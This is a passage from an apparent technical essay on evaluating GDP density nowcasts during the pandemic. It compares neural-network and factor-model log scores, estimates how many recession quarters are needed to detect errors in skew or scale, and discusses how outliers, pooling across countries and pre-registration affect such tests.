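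Neither version of the count is strong evidence, because the six comparisons involve only two outcomes. The comparisons can show only that the two quarters in the paper do not support the claim.

### Where the skew may come from

A simpler explanation for the pattern in the skews is that the longer tail is on the side away from normal growth in all twelve densities. The skew is negative when the mean is below 0.7% and positive when it is above.

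A nowcast's skew could have the same sign as the predicted shock without containing any information about the error. A network passes its inputs through several layers, and random changes in one layer multiply those in the next. Suppose the data imply a shock of −8 percentage points, and two layers each multiply it by either 0.7 or 1.3 with equal probability. The result is −13.5 a quarter of the time, −7.3 half of the time and −3.9 a quarter of the time. The average is still −8, but the skewness is −0.6. With a shock of +8, the skewness would be +0.6.

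Dropout's published skewness was −0.60 in June and +0.57 in September. The example is far simpler than the actual network, so its close match to these values is a coincidence. But it shows that a symmetric source of randomness can make a network's densities negatively skewed in a slump and positively skewed in a rebound. If this is the main cause, the skew gives the same information as the mean about whether growth is unusually low or high.

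### What the significance stars test

Five of the six dropout skews have stars for statistical significance, including all three for 2020:Q3. The stars are based on a test of whether 100 simulated predictions could plausibly have come from a density with no skew, so they don't show that the data confirm the asymmetry.

For n independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the sample skewness is approximately √(6/n), or 0.24 for 100 draws. A skewness of 0.72 is therefore about three standard errors from zero, and one of −0.43 is 1.8, which matches the pattern of significance stars in the paper.

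The standard error of the skewness depends on the number of draws, which the forecaster chooses. With 10,000 draws, it would be 0.024, and even the skewness of 0.06 in Bayes by Backprop's September density would be significant if it stayed the same. More draws make the estimate of the network's skewness more precise, but they add no evidence about GDP.

Simulation error also affects the means. Dropout's June mean for 2020:Q2 has a standard error of 3.15/√100, or 0.32 points, which is larger than its forecast error of +0.21 relative to the revised outcome. A new set of 100 draws with the same network and data could therefore have put the mean on the other side of the outcome and changed one of the six verdicts.

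### One quarter in an average of 44

At the end of the nowcasting window, the factor model's mean was −6.84 for 2020:Q2 and 3.07 for 2020:Q3. Actual growth was 1.38 points below the mean in Q2 and 4.40 points above it in Q3. Németh and Hadházi don't report the model's standard deviation, but it must be at least 0.69, because growth in Q2 was within two standard deviations of the mean, and below 2.2, because growth in Q3 was not. It is probably towards the lower end of that range, since the model's estimated noise alone gives about 0.65 and its typical error in the other 42 quarters was 0.64.

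The next table uses two plausible values, 0.7 and 1.0. Its scores, like the earlier ones, are approximations based on normal densities and do not come from the paper.

| Last nowcast of the quarter | Approximate log score, 2020:Q2 | Approximate log score, 2020:Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Factor model, standard deviation 0.7 | −2.5 | −20.3 |
| Factor model, standard deviation 1.0 | −1.9 | −10.6 |

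The three models score about the same in 2020:Q2, but in 2020:Q3 the dropout neural network's log score is 18.5 or 8.7 points higher than the factor model's, depending on the factor model's width. That one quarter adds 0.42 or 0.20 to the network's average advantage over all 44 quarters. By comparison, stochastic volatility improved the average log score by between 0.13 and 0.27 in the last nowcasts that Carriero and colleagues studied from 1985 to 2011. The neural network could therefore have a much higher average score even if the two models were equally good in every other quarter.

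Bayes by Backprop gained 19 points on the factor model in 2020:Q3, but it may have lost more than that in the other 42 quarters. If a normal density's standard deviation is half what it should be, its expected loss is 0.81 points of log score per quarter. The April figures suggest that Bayes by Backprop's densities might have been that narrow. If they were that narrow in all 42 quarters, it would have lost about 34 points. Without scores for each quarter, we can't tell whether the loss was larger than the gain.

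The CRPS would reduce the rebound's influence but not remove it. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the factor model has a CRPS of about 4.0 for 2020:Q3, compared with 0.7 for dropout (lower is better). This difference contributes 0.08 to the gap between their average scores over 44 quarters. A correct normal density with a typical error of 0.64 has an average CRPS of 0.36, so one quarter could still shift the comparison by about a fifth of that average.

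The comparison of point accuracy, which Németh and Hadházi do report, also depends heavily on the pandemic quarters. In the last nowcast, dropout's root mean squared error was 41% lower than the factor model's. The factor model's miss in 2020:Q3 accounts for about half of its total squared error over the 44 quarters and about three-quarters of the difference between the two models. Leaving out 2020:Q2 and 2020:Q3 reduces dropout's advantage to about 14%. Németh and Hadházi acknowledge that Bayes by Backprop's advantage also comes largely from the pandemic recession.

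Using the advance estimates would make the factor model look worse. Its error for 2020:Q2 would grow from −1.4 to −3.1, and with a standard deviation of 0.7, its log score would fall from −2.5 to −10.5. Dropout's log score would barely change, at −2.2, because its density was very wide by then. The conclusion that the factor model performed well in the downturn therefore depends on revised data that did not exist in 2020.

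The date of the nowcast matters even more. With dropout's April 2020 mean and a standard deviation of 0.7, the factor model would have scored about −59 instead of −124. A constant width would have been safer then, because dropout's density was still narrow while the collapse was under way.

Most of the dropout network's advantage over the factor model in the 2020:Q3 rebound came from a more accurate mean, not a wider density. A normal density centred on dropout's September mean, with a constant standard deviation of 0.7, would have scored −1.4 for that quarter, slightly better than dropout's −1.9. The same density centred on the June mean would have scored −0.6 for 2020:Q2, against dropout's −2.1. Measured against the advance estimates, dropout's extra width would have improved its score by about 0.8 in 2020:Q2 and 0.1 in 2020:Q3. Some of the accuracy may come from the data instead of the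 method, because the networks could draw on the full FRED-MD database while the factor model used only four series.

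## How many recession quarters would it take to tell?

The pandemic included only one collapse and one rebound, which is too little data to judge a changing scale or skew. To estimate roughly how many quarters would be enough, suppose the better density beats the other by an average of m log-score points per quarter, with a standard deviation of s. After n independent quarters, the Diebold–Mariano statistic will be around √n × m/s, so an expected value of 2 requires n = 4s²/m². The two derivations below are approximations made for this comparison and do not come from a published study.

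### Two sample sizes

For skew, let z be growth minus its mean, in standard deviations. A density with mild skewness g is approximately

φ(z)[1 + (g/6)H], with H = z³ − 3z.

Its gain in log score over a normal density with the same mean and variance is the logarithm of the square bracket, or about (g/6)H − (g²/72)H². If the skewed density is right, H averages g, because z³ averages g and z averages zero, and H² averages about 6. The average gain is therefore g²/6 − g²/12 = g²/12. Its variance is about (g²/36) × 6 = g²/6, so

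n = 4(g²/6)/(g²/12)² = 96/g².

With a skewness of −0.6, that is about 270 quarters.

To see how many quarters it takes to detect an error in scale, suppose two normal densities have the right mean, but one has the true standard deviation and the other has half of it. If z is the outcome's distance from the mean in true standard deviations, the correct density's log score is higher by −ln 2 + 1.5z². Since z² has mean 1 and variance 2, this difference has mean 0.81 and variance 4.5, so n = 4 × 4.5/0.81², or about 28 quarters.

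| What the worse density gets wrong | Average gain from correcting it | Standard deviation of the gain | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a skewness of −0.3 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 1,070 |
| Misses a skewness of −0.6 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 270 |
| Misses a skewness of −1.0 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 96 |
| True standard deviation 20% above the stated one | 0.04 | 0.31 | 270 |
| True standard deviation 50% above the stated one | 0.22 | 0.88 | 65 |
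| True standard deviation twice the stated one | 0.81 | 2.12 | 28 |
| True standard deviation half the stated one | 0.32 | 0.53 | 11 |

Failing to model a skewness of −0.6 is about as hard to detect as understating the scale by a sixth. Densities that are far too wide are the easiest to detect, which helps explain why the gains from stochastic volatility were so clear in the calm decades before 2008.

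The formula for skew is only approximate. For the two-piece normal with spreads of 3 and 1, whose skewness is −0.7, an exact calculation gives about 130 quarters instead of 200, because that curve also differs from a normal in its higher moments. An expected statistic of 2 gives only an even chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance takes twice as many quarters. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the skew. Having to estimate it raises the requirement further, because estimating one extra parameter from n quarters lowers the log score by about 1/(2n) per quarter. With 43 quarters, that is 0.012, more than a third of the gain from a skewness of −0.6.

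A more direct test needs less data. If an evaluator knows the right location and scale and tests only whether the standardised errors are skewed, a skewness of −0.6 is two standard errors from zero, again taking the standard error as √(6/n), after 67 quarters. But finding skewed errors doesn't show that a model which changes its skew from quarter to quarter produces better densities.

### The official count

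NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists a peak quarter and a trough quarter for every US recession. Under NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession runs from the month after the peak through the month of the trough. Applying the same convention to quarters gives 43 recession quarters across the 12 recessions since 1947, including two quarters in 2020. Only 13 of the 43 fall after 1984, the period that many of the real-time comparisons cover.

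With all 43 quarters, the expected test statistic is 0.8 for a missed skewness of −0.6 and 2.5 for a standard deviation that is twice the stated one. With only the 11 quarters after 1984 and outside 2020, the figures are 0.4 and 1.3, so a study confined to those quarters would often fail to detect even a doubled standard deviation. At the postwar rate of about one recession quarter every two years, the United States would take another four centuries to reach 270 recession quarters.

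The 43 quarters are also not independent, since they come in clusters of two to six. If score differences within the same recession have a correlation of 0.3, the 43 quarters carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

Which quarters count as recession also depends on the dating convention. The notes to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States* describe an alternative that includes the peak and leaves out the trough. The total is still 43 quarters, but 2020:Q2, the quarter of the collapse, drops out. The rebound quarter, 2020:Q3, which produced the largest score differences between the neural networks and the factor model, counts as expansion under both conventions.

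Skew would be easier to establish if it turns positive in expansions, as Delle Monache and colleagues estimate, because expansion quarters would also provide evidence. There have been about 320 quarters since 1947, enough in principle to detect a skewness of 0.6 in either direction, but estimating the models uses up many of them. A finding that skew improves nowcasts across both expansions and recessions would show that it helps on average, which is a weaker claim than that it helps in recessions.

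### What one extreme quarter does to a test

Suppose a model beats its rival by an average of 0.2 points of log score over 40 quarters, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The test statistic is 2.5. If the model then loses by 20 points in one additional quarter, the average falls to −0.29, the standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.50, and the statistic becomes −0.6. The rival now has the better average, but the difference isn't significant.

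A very large miss in a single quarter can erase a significant result but cannot create one. If one difference D is much larger than all the others, the average is close to D/n and its standard error is close to |D|/n, so the statistic approaches 1 or −1 however large D is.

The US results of Ferreira and colleagues fit this pattern. The results are sums of log-score differences for output from 1975 onwards, averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters. If 1% in their figures again means 0.01 points, the skewed model finished 45.8 points behind the symmetric one, and 45.3 of those points came from the pandemic quarters. Even this gap was not statistically significant. The full model finished 10.9 points ahead of the version in which volatility and skew do not affect the means, but it gained 11.1 points in the pandemic, so it was slightly behind over the other quarters. Because these are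 the improper tail-weighted log scores, they are better evidence of the pandemic's influence than of which model is best.

Extreme quarters can also reverse rankings of point nowcasts. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, nowcast quarterly growth in the euro area from 2006:Q1 to 2020:Q3. In the 11 recession quarters before 2020, an autoregression had a mean squared error 9% lower than a forecast that always equals the historical average. After the first three quarters of 2020 were added, its mean squared error was about three times the historical average's. Almost nine-tenths of the autoregression's total squared error over the 14 recession quarters came from its nowcast for 2020:Q3. Once the estimation data included the 2020 collapse, the autoregression became explosive and predicted −17.8% for that quarter, when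 the economy grew by 12.7%.

### What the usual remedies hide

The simplest remedy is to report results with and without 2020. This shows whether a ranking depends on the pandemic, but agreement between the two can be falsely reassuring. In Siliverstovs's comparison, a dynamic factor model had a mean squared error 61% below that of the historical average before 2020 and 62% below it with 2020 included. Yet in the 45 expansion quarters, the model's error was 33% higher than the historical average's. The pre-2020 result depended heavily on 2008:Q4 and 2009:Q1, so removing 2020 only made the ranking depend on a different crisis. Scoring recessions and expansions separately, however, brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

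Leaving out 2020 also discards the best evidence on how models handle extreme outcomes, and it favours models that give such outcomes almost no chance. The pandemic still affects the remaining scores, because the 2021 densities depend on data from 2020. Splitting the sample in more ways shows more about when each model does well, but it also gives more chances to pick a favourable result. Attolico reports five sets of average errors from 26 quarters: for the whole period, for the periods before, during and after the pandemic, and for the whole period without the pandemic.

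A cumulative plot avoids choosing a cut-off. It adds up the score differences from the first quarter onwards, so a steady advantage appears as a slope and a single decisive quarter as a jump. Siliverstovs plots squared errors this way. For densities, the same plot can be made with log scores, as *Minnesota BART* (2025) does for US GDP over 56 quarters. Large jumps stretch the vertical scale and hide smaller changes. In Siliverstovs's plot, the jumps of 2020 make the factor model's gains in the European debt crisis barely visible. The plot also doesn't show whether a jump reflects skill or luck.

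Siliverstovs therefore adds a second plot, which sorts the quarters from the smallest difference to the largest within expansions and recessions, and recalculates the relative error after adding each one. This shows how many quarters it takes to overturn a ranking, but it doesn't show the quarters in chronological order. And because the relative error is a ratio of totals, a model's overall advantage can shrink even when the added quarter is one it predicted better. In 2020:Q1, the factor model's squared error was 14.7 against 16.9 for the historical average. That was only 13% lower, so adding the quarter diluted a much larger average advantage.

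Reporting the CRPS beside the log score limits the influence of extreme outcomes. In the tail-weighted scores of Ferreira and colleagues, the skewed model's CRPS in the pandemic was only 7% worse than the symmetric model's, despite the very large gap in log score. The two rules can also disagree about which model is better. The full model's log score was 11 points higher than that of the version without effects on the means, but its CRPS was 4% worse in the same quarters. However, a model can get the probability of a collapse badly wrong with little effect on its CRPS.

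### Treating the pandemic as an outlier in estimation

Other remedies change the model instead of the evaluation. One is to freeze the parameters at their pre-pandemic values. This would have prevented the autoregression's explosive estimates, but it made Siliverstovs's factor model less accurate. With frozen parameters, the factor model predicted −3.7% for 2020:Q2 and 2.7% for 2020:Q3. With updated parameters, it predicted −4.8% and 5.1%, closer to the outcomes of −11.8% and 12.7%. Freezing every model's parameters in a comparison can therefore improve one model's predictions and worsen another's.

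Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, let volatility change through both lasting shifts and jumps that disappear at once. An extreme quarter then need not keep the densities wide for years, and they found the densities much less sensitive to outliers. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they warned that ignoring uncertainty about when outliers occur produces strikingly narrow densities. Deleting 2020 from the estimation data carries the same risk, because the model is then estimated on a history without such quarters.

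These treatments can also make it harder to compare scale and skew. If only one of two models has an outlier component, that model may score better after 2020 because of it. A researcher who added the component after seeing the pandemic also used knowledge that no forecaster had in 2019.

### Pooling countries

More countries mean more recessions, but many of those recessions happen at the same time. If score differences in the same quarter have a correlation of ρ between any two of k countries, the k countries are worth

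k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirteen countries are worth 3.8 with a correlation of 0.2, and 1.9 with a correlation of 0.5. If each had 43 recession quarters at the same dates as the United States, reaching 270 independent quarters would require a correlation below 0.1. An evaluator can allow for this by averaging the score differences across countries within each quarter and then testing the quarterly averages.

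For the pandemic, the most extreme case, *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) reports separate results for growth in 2020–2023. In the autumn forecasts for the current year, 80% intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts contained actual growth 36 percentage points less often than they should have, while those from an autoregression fell short by only 4 points. In the spring forecasts, the Fund's intervals scored much better than the autoregression's. These results are weaker evidence than seven countries would normally provide, because one global shock drove much of the forecast error in all of them.

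Plagborg-Møller and colleagues counted 99 country-years of banking crises and 47 of currency crises in thirteen advanced economies from 1980 to 2016, whereas the United States had only two banking crises in that time. The extra crises did not reveal a common pattern across countries. No variable had a sizeable effect on skew in more than a few countries, and average skew was negative in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands but positive in Australia, Italy and Canada. A pooled model that assumed the same skew everywhere would average these positive and negative values together. In a published comment on the study, the economist Mark Gertler agreed that there are too few data to link financial indicators precisely to the higher moments of growth, and suggested doing more to account for differences between countries.

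### Monthly data and longer histories

Monthly data provide more recession observations, but the 12 US recessions since 1947 lasted only 124 months in total, which is still fewer than 270, and neighbouring months are even less independent than neighbouring quarters. Monthly data also measure something slightly different from GDP. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the dating committee gives most weight to payroll employment and real personal income excluding transfers. A skewed density for employment need not imply one for GDP, and employment and GDP can diverge for long periods. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) found that a gap between US output and labour market indicators remained after BEA's latest upward revision of GDP. Monthly series are more useful for estimating a model's scale and skew, as in Labonne's work, than for replacing GDP as the outcome.

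Including the years 1857 to 1945 adds 149 recession quarters, but the full record of 192 is still too small. The economy was also different then, with contractions lasting 21.6 months on average from 1854 to 1919, compared with 10.3 months after 1945. The older data are poorer too. For the United Kingdom, Ferreira and colleagues had only annual GDP figures for 1939–1954 and drew straight lines between them, which smooths away the quarterly surprises that would reveal skew.

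The choice of starting year can matter even within the modern data. With US data from 1975, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues could not distinguish between a low average growth rate with positive skew and a high one with negative skew. When they started in 1980 instead, leaving out five erratic years, they found clear evidence of negative skew.

### Archived densities and tests fixed in advance

An archive of densities as forecasters issued them would remove hindsight about data, parameters and model design, though it would not add recessions. The ECB, for example, has revised its short-term models partly to improve density forecasts of euro area growth, and an archive could preserve those forecasts. It would need to hold whole densities to be useful for studying skew, not just bands like the New York Fed's.

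The evaluator would also need to choose the nowcast date, GDP release, scoring rule, rival model and treatment of extreme quarters before the outcomes arrive. Otherwise there are too many ways to find a significant difference by chance. Twenty independent comparisons of equally good models will produce, on average, one significant difference at the 5% level. The rival should have the same mean and standard deviation as the nowcast in every quarter, so that only the shape differs.

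The drawback is that, at the postwar rate of recessions, a US archive would need about 50 years to collect the 28 recession quarters needed to detect a doubling of the scale. Adding other countries would shorten the wait only to the extent that their recessions come at different times.
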